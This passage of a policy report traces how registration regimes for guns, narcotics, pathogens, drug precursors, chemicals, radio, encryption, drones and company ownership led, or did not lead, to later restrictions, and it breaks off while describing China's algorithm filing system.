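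Harcourt's and Halbrook's findings are mostly compatible. Harcourt is right that the general law became looser, and even The Washington Times, in a review friendly to Halbrook, accepts that the 1938 law relaxed some restrictions. Halbrook is right that this did nothing for Jews, and that people who had obeyed a democratic government's registration rule were exposed when a murderous government replaced it. But three arrest reports are far too little evidence for his larger claim that disarmament by registry cleared the way for the pogrom of November 1938 and the genocide. The regime wanted to disarm Jews because it hated them, and the registry at most helped it find some of the guns.

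### Passing a ban and carrying it out

Outside Germany, the main bans and freezes compare as follows.

| Restriction | Years after registration began | What happened shortly before | Records available to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine guns, 1986 | 52 | No single event | Full register, which identified the exempt guns |
| New York City assault weapons, 1991 | 24 | Record homicides, fear of drug gangs | Permit records, which the police used to write to owners |
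| Australian long guns, 1996 | Varied by state | Port Arthur | Lists in some states only |
| British handguns, 1997 | 77 | Dunblane | Certificates for all lawful handguns |
| Australian handguns, 2003 | Several decades | Monash University | State registers |
| New Zealand semi-automatics, 2019 | Most were unregistered | Christchurch | Records of military-style models only |
| Canadian rifles, 2020 | Many were unregistered | Nova Scotia | Records of restricted models, and Quebec's own registry |
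| Canadian handguns, 2022 | 88 | Nova Scotia and Uvalde | Full register, which officials used to block transfers |

Five of the eight restrictions followed a registry of the same guns: those on machine guns, New York's assault weapons, and handguns in Britain, Australia and Canada. Officials relied on the records to carry out at least three of them, and the certificates must have made the British and Australian buybacks easier to check. There is much less evidence that a registry helped any of the five to pass. New York is the most plausible case, because the council's law required notices to be mailed and extended the ban to guns people already owned. Even there, the surviving reasons for the ban are about murders and drug gangs.

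A list of guns makes a ban easier to enforce, but that doesn't seem to have decided how readily governments acted. New Zealand, which had no list of most of the guns, passed a ban 26 days after its massacre, while Britain, which had certificates for every lawful handgun, took more than 11 months to pass the first of its two. Britain waited for a public inquiry, so the difference in timing is weak evidence of how much each parliament wanted a ban. It does suggest that legislators in a hurry give little weight to how the guns will be collected.

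The registries may have had more influence on the kind of restriction owners faced. A government with a list can write to every owner and demand the guns, as New York did. It can also exempt every registered gun and be fairly sure that nobody is adding new ones, as the United States did with machine guns and Canada with handguns. Governments without lists in New Zealand and Australia still confiscated guns, so registration did not determine whether owners lost their property, but it made ignoring a confiscation law riskier.

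Most of these cases are famous because a ban followed, so they can't show how often gun registries end in bans. They also involve guns that had been on sale for decades and that millions of voters owned or feared. Where a ban did follow registration, it usually took more than twenty years and a killing that the whole country heard about.

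## What happened after drugs, pathogens and chemicals were registered?

Registered gun owners lost their guns only after a government made a new rule, but doctors and chemical companies have also faced tighter control under the same laws that required them to register. American tax officials and judges interpreted one registration law so strictly that it nearly banned a common medical practice, and the European Union put registration, licences and bans into a single regulation. American rules on dangerous pathogens and on the ingredients of illegal drugs instead grew through a series of new laws.

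### Doctors under the Harrison Act

The Harrison Act of 1914 was written as a registration and tax law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harrison Act 38 Stat. 785 (1914)*, Congress passed it at the Treasury's request to carry out the 1912 Hague Convention against the narcotics trade, and based it on the power to tax. From 1 March 1915, anyone who made, imported, sold or gave away opium, coca leaves or drugs derived from them had to register a name and place of business with the local tax collector and pay $1 a year, and the Act gave the collector no power to refuse them (US Congress, *Public Acts of the Sixty-Third Congress of the United States*, 1914).

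The Act also imposed duties of conduct on registered dealers, so they were at level 2 from the start. They could sell to one another only on official order forms, which buyer and seller had to keep for two years and show to federal, state or city inspectors. An unregistered person caught with the drugs had to prove an exemption, such as a prescription, or face up to five years in prison. A doctor could supply patients without order forms, but only "in the course of his professional practice".

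The New York Academy of Medicine's *"FEAR Narcotic Drugs!" The Passage of the Harrison Act* describes how concessions softened the medical profession's opposition to the bill. But the Act's wording caused trouble because it left unclear whether a doctor could prescribe maintenance doses, which keep an addicted patient comfortable without trying to end the addiction.

The question reached the US Supreme Court in *Webb v. United States* (1919). Webb, a doctor in Memphis, and Goldbaum, a druggist, had registered and paid the tax, and Goldbaum had kept the required records. In eleven months, Webb had issued more than 4,000 morphine prescriptions at 50 cents each, and Goldbaum had bought thirty times as much morphine as the average druggist. One visitor from another state received ten prescriptions at once, each in a different false name. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an order for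 morphine meant only to maintain a habit was not a prescription. The majority wrote that calling it one would be "so plain a perversion of meaning" that the point needed no discussion.

Webb's practice had been close to a morphine shop, but the ruling also applied to careful doctors. The Treasury issued the ruling as a formal decision, and *Opium, Etc., and Compounds, Manufacturers*, part of a 1927 compilation of tax laws, still listed it. Dozens of cities opened clinics to supply addicted people, but by the mid-1920s Treasury agents had pressed nearly all the clinics to close. Many patients turned to the black market.

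The US Supreme Court later read the Act more narrowly. In *Linder v. United States* (1925), it unanimously reversed the conviction of a registered doctor who had given an addicted woman one tablet of morphine and three of cocaine, and wrote that the Act did not prescribe how doctors should treat addiction. Federal officials largely kept to their stricter interpretation, and few doctors were willing to risk prosecution by testing it.

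Maintenance prescribing had therefore gone from a registered activity to a nearly banned one within four years of the Act taking effect, and Congress had never voted on the change. (Congress did amend the Act in February 1919, but the judges in *Webb* were interpreting the original text.)

Registration alone doesn't explain this. In 1916 the same court had interpreted the same Act narrowly, holding that its ban on possession did not cover ordinary users, who had no duty to register. By the time of *Webb*, the country had fought a war, and the states had ratified alcohol Prohibition less than seven weeks earlier. Britain passed its Dangerous Drugs Act in 1920, partly to carry out the same Hague Convention. Its regulations let doctors supply drugs as far as their profession required, which is very like the wording of the American exemption. But in Britain a committee of doctors, chaired by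 Sir Humphry Rolleston, settled what the wording meant. In 1926 the committee advised that maintenance could be proper treatment for patients who were unable to stop, and the government accepted its advice.

Still, the Harrison Act was necessary for what happened in America. Most lawyers of the time thought that Congress could not regulate medicine directly, so without a law based on the taxing power, federal prosecutors would have had nothing to charge Webb with. The order forms may also have helped prosecutors, since an inspector could have added up Goldbaum's forms to see how much morphine he was buying, although the judges did not give the source of their figures.

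### Laboratories before and after the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because owning plague bacteria was legal. Congress addressed this the next year in a broad antiterrorism act passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. The act required the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to control their transfer, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

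From April 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received a select agent. Officials could refuse or withdraw registration if a laboratory was not equipped to handle the agents safely, so registration was a licence for transfers from the beginning. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never sent it elsewhere did not have to register.

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act three weeks after the first death. It barred several groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and nationals of countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. In June 2002 the Bioterrorism Act extended registration to every laboratory that possessed or used the agents and required an FBI background check for anyone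 with access to them, which brought possession to level 3.

In 2008, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher with authorised access, had sent the anthrax letters, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. In October 2012, a new rule introduced the stricter tier. For the most dangerous agents, it required employers to assess whether staff were trustworthy and to keep monitoring them. These duties applied to people who already needed approval, so the rule did not move them up the scale. It also removed several less dangerous agents from the list.

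The attacks are an obvious common cause of the controls in 2001 and 2002, though they can't have caused the 1996 registry. Congress acted too soon after them to have learned much from five years of transfer records. It had also wanted broader controls before the registry existed. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* quotes the finding in the 1996 Act that both the transfer and the possession of dangerous agents should be regulated. Britain passed similar controls on laboratories in December 2001 without receiving any anthrax letters, which suggests that fear of terrorism was enough to prompt them.

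The registry probably still affected what Congress did. Investigators looking for the source of the spores had no complete list of laboratories that held anthrax, because the law had covered only transfers. Legislators therefore had a specific gap to close, and they already had a list of agents and an office to run the programme. Congress would probably have passed a similar law without the registry, but might have taken longer to draft it.

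These rules have not expanded in every area, and after a quarter of a century, advocates are still asking for tighter control of synthetic genes. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticizes the rules for covering synthetic DNA or RNA that can produce a whole listed virus but omitting shorter sequences that could also be dangerous.

### The cost to research

According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the rules could hinder research on vaccines and treatments and so leave the public less safe. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that government agencies also added their own stricter requirements for laboratories, including a Defense Department directive.

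Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 to test whether research had suffered. The field grew, with more papers and authors each year and more institutions working together. But researchers published far fewer papers per million dollars of American funding, so by this measure the work had become roughly two to five times as expensive. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the select agent rules.

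The rise in cost is hard to attribute to the rules alone. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, and some of the money paid for secure buildings and for newcomers who had not yet published. Fear also affected laboratories. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, before the PATRIOT Act passed. The faster turnover of authors is better evidence that the rules were a burden, because researchers could compare it with turnover for another organism. But the new money may also have increased turnover by attracting people who never meant to stay.

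### From chemical dealers to cold tablets

American controls on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, began with record-keeping and eventually limited how much cold medicine a person could buy. Methamphetamine makers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ordinary decongestants. Each law covered a source of these chemicals that they were using at the time.

| Law | Where makers were getting supplies | What the law added | Highest level |
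|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, 1988 | Chemical dealers | Dealers keep records, identify customers and report suspicious orders, and officials can stop imports and exports | 2 for domestic sales |
| Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act, 1993 | Ephedrine tablets, which the 1988 Act exempted | Distributors register, and the tablets lose their exemption | 3 |
| Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, 1996 | Pseudoephedrine tablets | Controls on these too, except for ordinary retail packs | 3 |
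| Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, 2005 | Retail packs from shops | Purchase limits, identity checks and a logbook of buyers | 4 |

The 1993 law required what it called "registration", but this was a licence by the definitions used here, because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could refuse an applicant whose registration it considered contrary to the public interest. Moving from level 1 or 2 to level 3 therefore took five years, and moving to a cap took another twelve.

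President George W. Bush signed the last of these laws in March 2006. It limited each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day, or about 146 30-milligram tablets, and 9 grams in 30 days. Congress was following the states. Oklahoma had put the tablets behind pharmacy counters in 2004, a few months after a methamphetamine maker shot dead a state trooper, and many other states had copied it.

The DEA's list of chemical distributors did little to make the limit on cold medicine sales possible, since most of the shops affected had never had to register as distributors. But the earlier controls probably helped cause the limit. If methamphetamine makers had still been able to buy barrels of ephedrine from a dealer, they would have had little reason to buy up cold medicine from pharmacies, and legislators would have had little reason to limit its sale. The limit mostly affected people with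 colds, who had little reason to fight the earlier laws because those laws didn't target them.

This case fits Volokh's argument that evasion of a mild rule creates demand for a harsher one. The pattern continued after 2006. Police found fewer home laboratories for a couple of years, but then makers began sending groups of buyers from pharmacy to pharmacy, each buying less than the limit. Oregon already required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and Mississippi began requiring one in 2010. Both states dropped the requirement in 2022. By then, most methamphetamine in the United States came from Mexican producers, who could make it without pseudoephedrine.

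### Europe's chemical registry

In December 2006 the EU adopted REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The possibility of bans was clear from the title. Before REACH, officials knew little about the roughly 100,000 substances already on the European market in 1981, because only newer ones needed testing. REACH requires a company to register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and to supply data on its hazards and uses.

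Registration itself is level 1, though the tests can be expensive. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which keeps the registry, issued 13,600 positive registration decisions and 151 negative ones in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The negative decisions went to companies that had not supplied complete data or paid the fee. Authorisation is level 3, because after a set date nobody may use a listed substance without permission for that use. Restriction is level 4 and can mean a total ban or a limit on particular uses.

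REACH provides something that the gun cases lacked, a count of everything on the list. CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed* reports that companies had registered 21,551 substances by the final deadline for existing chemicals in May 2018. By the time of ECHA's 2019 mapping, the total was 21,723, according to Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA maps REACH chemicals*. In *Grouping speeds up regulatory action* (2020), ECHA counted about 390 of these as already under what it calls regulatory risk management:

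390 ÷ 21,723 ≈ 1.8%

About 6,600 of the registered substances are only intermediates, which factories use up under strict controls while making other substances. Excluding them, the share regulated is at most 2.6 per cent. A further 330 substances were under consideration for risk management. If authorities had regulated them all, the share regulated would have been 3.3 per cent of all registered substances, including intermediates.

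The figure of 390 only approximates how many substances later became subject to authorisation or restriction. It includes substances on the Candidate List, from which officials choose what to put forward for authorisation, and some pesticides and other substances that different laws control. It also includes substances that Europe had restricted before anyone registered them, because REACH took over bans from a 1976 directive. But authorities had not yet categorised about 86 per cent of registered substances, so many companies had escaped restriction only because nobody had reviewed their files.

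More recent figures are also low. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026) reports 253 entries on the Candidate List. Companies registered an average of 361 new substances a year between 2021 and 2025, while officials added about nine a year to the Candidate List. If companies had registered new substances at that rate since the 2019 mapping and none had been removed, the registry would have held about 24,000 by the end of 2025, and the Candidate List would equal about 1.1 per cent of that total. The authorisation list had 59 entries after its 2022 update, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the same total.

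The share of registered substances that were later restricted is harder to calculate, because one restriction can cover a whole chemical family. The EU has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, and six more are in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Five countries have also proposed a restriction on PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in non-stick coatings, that would cover more than 10,000 substances. Most of these are unregistered, so a percentage of registered substances would leave out most of what the ban covers.

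The share also depends on which substances officials examine. Between 2019 and 2023, ECHA concentrated its screening on substances sold in large volumes and on groups resembling known hazards (IEU Monitoring, 2024, reposting an ECHA statement).

| Substances examined | Number | Officials saw a need, or possible need, for further action |
|---|---|---|
| Newly above 100 tonnes a year in 2024 | 119 | 18 (15%) |
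| Screened in 2019–2023 | 6,000 | About 1,900 (32%) |
| Full evaluations finished by the end of 2019 | 117 | 57 (49%) |

Officials choose substances for full evaluation because they already suspect a problem, so it isn't surprising that about half need further action. The first row is a better guide to what to expect from a large new registration requirement. Even there, the further action may be only an official hazard classification, which mainly affects labels. For more than two thirds of the 1,900 substances, the authorities first needed more data to confirm the hazard.

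In one case, the duty to supply data for registration led to tighter control of a chemical before officials banned anything. A company that had registered a peroxide used in making rubber and plastics proposed a 90-day rat study, which ECHA accepted. The study found damage to the male reproductive organs. The company then classified the peroxide as toxic to reproduction and stopped supporting some of its uses, including widespread use by professional workers. ECHA reports that only industrial sites now use it.

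But European legislators had already been passing bans on chemicals for thirty years before the registry, so it did not persuade them to accept bans. It helped them identify which chemicals to ban and gave officials grounds to leave others alone. By 2019 authorities had reviewed about 700 substances and proposed no further action on them.

In the United States, few restrictions followed the registration of chemicals while the law made bans difficult. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the government compiled an inventory of about 62,000 chemicals. Over the next forty years, it used its general power under the Act to limit only about five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, partly because a court overturned its asbestos ban in 1991 as insufficiently justified. Congress relaxed the legal test in 2016, and officials have since banned or limited several more chemicals, including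 most uses of the solvent methylene chloride. Because the inventory existed throughout, the change in the legal test better explains the new bans.

### Who decides, and when

The chances that opponents of a registry have to object to a tighter rule depend on how the rule is made. If it requires a new statute, as it did for pathogens and precursors, Congress has to vote each time, although the vote may come three weeks after an attack. These two cases best match the fear of a slippery slope. In both, Congress was reacting to a crime or a new source of supply rather than to anything in the registry's files.

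When the first law includes the power to restrict, the main political fight comes at the start. In 2006, a chemical company could read what officials might later do to its products and lobby against it. Afterwards, it could contest the evidence on a particular substance but had little chance of removing the power to restrict. Counting REACH as a registry that led to restrictions would be misleading, because the same vote created the registry and the power to restrict.

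Opponents get the least warning when restrictions grow through the interpretation of an existing law. Doctors negotiated an exemption in the Harrison Act, then lost much of its protection in a case about a man who sold prescriptions for 50 cents. The risk came from the phrase about professional practice, which someone would eventually have to define. The duty to register a name and address played little part because it left almost nothing to interpret.

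A registration law can also lead to restrictions by more than one route. The first restriction under the Harrison Act needed no vote in Congress, but later ones came by statute. Congress ended the legal manufacture of heroin in 1924, and in 1970 it replaced the Harrison Act with a law under which officials can refuse to register a dealer.

Restrictions on doctors came about four years after registration began and restrictions on laboratories about five, while most gun bans took more than twenty. This may be partly because there are far fewer doctors and scientists than gun owners, which makes them easier to overrule.

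## What happened after radio stations, encryption, drones and company owners were registered?

Controls on radio, encryption, drones and company ownership have tightened in some cases and loosened in others. Controls on guns, pathogens and drug ingredients, which are useful to far fewer people, mostly tightened over the decades. The United States moved from registering radio stations to licensing them and added a duty for drone owners, but it replaced most licences for exporting encryption with reviews and notices. It also exempted almost all companies from naming their owners 15 months after it opened a registry for that information.

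### A licence nobody could refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 required anyone who sent radio signals across state lines to hold a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. This was registration as defined here, because the Secretary had to grant the licence to any qualified American who applied. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*, quotes the House committee that recommended the bill. The committee described the scheme as "an enumeration of the wireless stations", much like the government's system for documenting merchant ships. The Attorney General told the Secretary the same thing two months after the Act passed.

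The Act also contained rules of conduct (reprinted in Lewis, 1931, *Radio Laws of the United States*). Every station had to stop transmitting for a distress call. Private stations could not use wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, and hobbyists needed special permission to use wavelengths above 200 metres or more than one kilowatt of power. Every licence had to state that the President could close the station in time of "war or public peril or disaster".

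President Wilson used that power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. In the U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), he cited the 1912 Act as his authority for taking over some stations and closing others. According to *War!* (1917), in the main amateur league's magazine, QST, officials then mailed every licensed amateur an order to lower their aerials, disconnect their sets and return a form confirming they had done so. Anyone who failed to return the form could expect "a rigid investigation".

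This resembles the letters that New York's police sent to rifle owners in 1992, except that the power to close stations had been in the law from the start. The order also covered receivers, which needed no licence and so were missing from the list. *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of amateur radio, reports that Baltimore's radio club sent out "sealing parties" that closed more than 235 stations, and that sheriff's deputies and police closed over 300 around Buffalo, where the city set up a listening post to catch any still transmitting.

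The wartime ban on amateur radio transmission ended in November 1919, after 31 months (ARRL, *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*). The navy had asked Congress for permanent control of radio, but a House committee shelved the bill after amateurs and radio companies protested. The ban therefore did not follow Higgs's pattern, in which emergency powers outlive the emergency.

### Six stations to a channel

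Before the war there were more than enough frequencies for every station, so it hardly mattered that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse to register anyone. Broadcasting made frequencies scarce in the early 1920s. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary, began to treat the registry as a licensing system, and the courts stopped him twice.

The first dispute concerned a telegraph company, Intercity Radio, which had been sending messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused to renew it because he could not find a wavelength that would not interfere with other stations. A federal appeals court ruled in February 1923 that Hoover could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference, but had to issue the licence.

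Hoover kept some order in broadcasting by assigning frequencies and hours. But by November 1925, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 judgment in *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U. S*, broadcasters had 96 channels for almost 600 stations, or about six to a channel, and 175 more applications were waiting. A national conference of the radio industry opposed squeezing stations any further and asked Congress for a new law.

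Zenith, a radio manufacturer, held a licence to broadcast near Chicago for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting on a different wavelength and at other hours. The government prosecuted Zenith and lost in April 1926. Wilkerson (1926), in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, held that Congress had withheld from the Secretary of Commerce the power to add his own restrictions, and that a criminal law must be clear about what it forbids.

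Wilkerson's ruling was narrower than its reputation. He accepted that Zenith's broadcasts fell under the Act's own limit on private stations, but breaking that limit carried a $100 penalty, and prosecutors had charged a more serious offence. Hoover could have appealed, or perhaps sought the smaller penalty, but he asked for a legal opinion instead. On 8 July 1926 the Acting Attorney General advised that Hoover had no authority over a station's frequency, power or hours. The next day Hoover gave up regulating stations and asked them to regulate themselves.

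Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven and a half months, on whatever frequencies they liked, and older stations changed frequency and raised their power. President Coolidge asked Congress for a law in December. The Radio Act of 23 February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence only if it found that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". This brought radio to level 3, fourteen and a half years after registration began. In 1929 the same Judge Wilkerson upheld the commission's power to shut a station that lacked a licence, according to the magazine Radio Broadcast. The 1927 Act had given the congressional authorisation for licensing that he had found missing in the Zenith case.

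### Why Congress chose licensing

The usual explanation for the 1927 Act is that frequencies are scarce. The U.S. Supreme Court described "a fixed natural limitation" on how many stations can operate without interfering with one another. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1959 that land is scarce too, yet governments do not usually give it out by licence. He proposed selling frequencies as property.

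In late 1926 an Illinois court ordered a new radio station to keep at least 50 kilocycles away from an established one, because the older station had used its frequency first. If other courts had followed, stations would have gained something like ownership of their frequencies. Congress knew of the ruling, and on 8 December it passed a resolution requiring stations to sign away any such claim before they could get or renew a licence.

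Thomas Hazlett, another economist, argues in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that the 1927 Act was a bargain that protected established broadcasters from new competitors and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium. He suspects that Hoover let the airwaves fall into chaos to force Congress to act. An article from the Hoover Institution repeats a line Hazlett found in Hoover's memoirs, where Hoover complained that one obstacle to legislation was "the very success of the voluntary system we had created". The line gives Hazlett's suspicion some support, but Hoover wrote it long afterwards and doesn't admit to a plan.

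Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress rejected property rights deliberately but give a different reason. They read the hearings and debates and found legislators worried that a few owners would buy up the stations and decide what Americans could hear. Once the frequencies had run out, nobody could start a rival station the way they could start a rival newspaper. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences. Moss and Fein point out that a bargain for the broadcasters' benefit would be unlikely to include this rule, since it reduced the number of people who could buy their stations.

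All of these explanations would apply even if the 1912 registry had never existed. The frequencies would still have filled up, and interference might have come sooner because nobody would have been assigning channels. Britain, a rough comparison, ended up with much tighter control without ever having an open registry. Its Post Office had been able to refuse most radio licences since 1904, and in 1922 it gave a single company the right to broadcast.

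One sign that the registry helped cause later restrictions is that its chief, Hoover, had been asking Congress since the early 1920s for the power to refuse entries. His department already assigned frequencies and was best placed to see that they were running out. The registry's collapse in July 1926 also gave Congress a reason to hurry. The registry's weakness therefore probably affected when licensing came, though it had protected broadcasters until then.

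### Encryption exports, from licence to notice

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War the American government treated it as a weapon, and anyone exporting a strong encryption product needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 companies could get fairly quick approval to export mass-market software, but only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

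Computers could soon break keys within these limits. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. American companies therefore had to sell foreign customers products that a graduate student could break, while researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

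In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, whose export bureau has since also written export controls on AI models. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted key recovery. The White House abandoned this approach in September 1999, and new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. They let companies export products with keys of any length to most private customers after submitting them for a single government technical review. Anyone who published source code freely only had to send the government a notice saying where to find it.

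The National Security Agency and the FBI had resisted looser encryption controls for years, warning, correctly, that terrorists and foreign armies could use the same products. The opposition to them was unusually broad. Software companies were losing sales, banks and online shops needed secure payments, civil-liberties groups were suing, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. In May 1999 an appeals panel also ruled, by two votes to one, that licensing encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the full court withdrew that opinion for rehearing, so it never became settled law. It is hard to tell which of these pressures mattered most, but foreign competition and the failure of key recovery would probably have led the government to loosen the controls even without the lawsuit.

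Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for giving the government a way to read encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then American companies and their customers relied on strong encryption, and a new restriction would have hurt them immediately.

Encryption also had a real registry for a few years. In June 2010 the Commerce Department stopped reviewing many products and let companies classify their own, provided they registered first and then sent in a yearly report. In September 2016 it abolished the separate registration and moved the questions into the report. In 2021 it stopped requiring notices for most published source code. Registration here was part of a move away from licensing, and officials dropped it when they found that the yearly report could serve the same purpose.

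### Drone owners and their serial numbers

American pilots reported 238 drone sightings in 2014 and more than 650 in roughly the first seven months of 2015. With Christmas sales approaching, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced registration through an emergency rule that took effect on 21 December 2015. Owners of drones heavier than 250 grams had to pay $5, give their name and address, and mark their aircraft with a registration number. Registration was level 1 for hobbyists because the FAA issued the number automatically.

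John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, sued over the drone registration rule without a lawyer. In 2012 Congress had forbidden the FAA to make any new rule about model aircraft, and on 19 May 2017 a federal appeals court held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that the registration rule was plainly such a rule. About 820,000 people had registered by then. The FAA offered refunds and said it would delete the records of hobbyists who asked. But the drone industry's main trade association wanted registration back, and Congress restored it on 12 December 2017 with a single sentence in a long defence bill. Congress could do this because the ruling had rested entirely on the 2012 law.

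The added duty was remote identification, which was a move to level 2. A drone broadcasts its serial number, its position and, in most cases, the position of the person flying it. The FAA published the rule in January 2021 and required pilots to comply from September 2023, but did not begin enforcing it until March 2024.

Remote identification depends on the registry because the drone broadcasts a serial number, which police use the registry to match to an owner. The drafters also reused the registry's boundaries, so a hobbyist's drone that is too light to need registration doesn't have to broadcast either. The system would still have been some use without a registry, because the drone also broadcasts the pilot's position, so an officer could walk there, and the manufacturer might know who had bought the drone.

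There is less evidence that registration was a political condition. Congress ordered work on remote identification in July 2016, when the registry was about seven months old and there was little evidence of whether it worked. The police and security agencies wanted remote identification because they couldn't use the registry alone to find out who owned a drone hovering over a stadium. This limit probably helped their case, which is a mild form of Volokh's argument about first rules that disappoint people.

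Companies that hoped to deliver parcels or film crowds by drone also had a reason to accept remote identification. Security agencies had held up plans for routine flights over people until drones could be identified remotely, and the FAA published rules allowing many such flights on the same day that it published the identification rule. It had already loosened its rules in 2016, when it replaced case-by-case permission for commercial flights with a standard pilot's certificate.

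Limits on foreign drones came later and had a different origin. Officials feared that drones from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, could send data to China. Congress barred the armed forces from buying Chinese drones in 2019 and extended the ban to other federal agencies in 2023. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added new foreign-made drones to a list of equipment it will not approve for sale.

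None of these measures needed the registry. The purchasing bans applied to the government itself, and the FCC, which succeeded the Radio Commission of 1927, could block new models because drones contain radio transmitters. People could keep flying drones they already owned. The registry records each drone's make and model, so it would help officials if they decided to ground those too. So far, the registry has affected foreign drones less than a separate approval system that already existed.

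### The registry of company owners

Criminals can hide money in companies whose real owners are unknown. In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. Large firms, banks and several other kinds of business were exempt, often because the government already knew who owned them. The registry opened on 1 January 2024, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file.

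Small-business groups objected to the paperwork and to criminal penalties for people who might never have heard of the law. They also said that Congress had no power to demand the names, and a judge in Alabama agreed in March 2024. In December a judge in Texas blocked the law across the country, weeks before the deadline for existing companies. The reporting requirement was then reinstated and suspended several times as higher courts intervened. On 21 March 2025 the new Trump administration exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and the Treasury expected there to be about 12,000 of them.

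The Treasury's rule moved nearly all the companies on the list from level 1 back to level 0. It left the Act in place, so a later administration could bring the duty to register back. Opponents fought the registry before it had run long enough to tell whether it caught money launderers.

### Danger, numbers and organised opposition

| Case | Danger | People or firms affected | Organised pressure | What followed |
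|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1912 | Interference, which every listener could hear | Almost 600 broadcasters by 1925 | The radio industry asked for a new law | Licensing in 1927 |
| Encryption exports | Criminals and foreign states could hide messages | Probably hundreds of exporters | Software companies and civil-liberties groups fought the controls | Reviews and notices from 2000, then fewer of both |
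| Drones, 2015 | Collisions and attacks | About 820,000 owners by 2017 | Hobbyists objected, but the industry accepted registration | An added duty, and freer commercial flying |
| Company owners, 2024 | Hidden money | About 32 million companies | Small-business groups sued and lobbied | Repeal for domestic companies in 2025 |

The seriousness of the danger is a poor predictor of how tightly each of these was later controlled. Interference that spoils a radio concert does less harm than a terrorist's unreadable message, yet radio ended up under the tightest control. Support for a radio law was easier to win because voters could hear the interference at home and every new station made it worse, whereas most people never notice money laundering or a criminal's use of encryption.

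The number of registrants also doesn't explain much about whether the rules lasted. The ownership registry became unpopular because it covered 32 million companies, but a much smaller group brought down the encryption controls, and 820,000 drone owners could not hold on to the exemption that Taylor had won for them in court.

The strength of organised opposition fits the outcomes best. In three of the cases the lobby's position was on record before the decision, which reduces the risk of calling a lobby strong only because it won: the radio conference had asked for legislation in 1925, half the House had signed the encryption bill, and the small-business groups had won in court. What each group stood to gain seems to matter as much as its size. Established broadcasters could expect a licence to protect them from newcomers, and commercial drone operators could expect remote identification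 to open up new kinds of flight. Software exporters and small companies got nothing in return for the obligations placed on them.

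## What has followed AI registration in China and the European Union?

China is the clearest case so far of AI registration working like a licence. Chinese AI companies have far fewer ways to resist their government than American software companies, which could fight encryption controls in Congress and in the courts. The European Union also requires registration, but it created that duty and the power to take a model off the market in the same law.

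### Filing an algorithm in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, began registering recommendation algorithms on 1 March 2022. These programs choose which videos, news or products an app shows, and the rules also cover programs that rank search results or assign deliveries. A company must register its algorithms if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means that it could influence what many people think or help them organise.

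The company files online within ten working days of launching the service, submitting its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for publication. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number. Under the rules, officials can withhold the number only if documents are missing.

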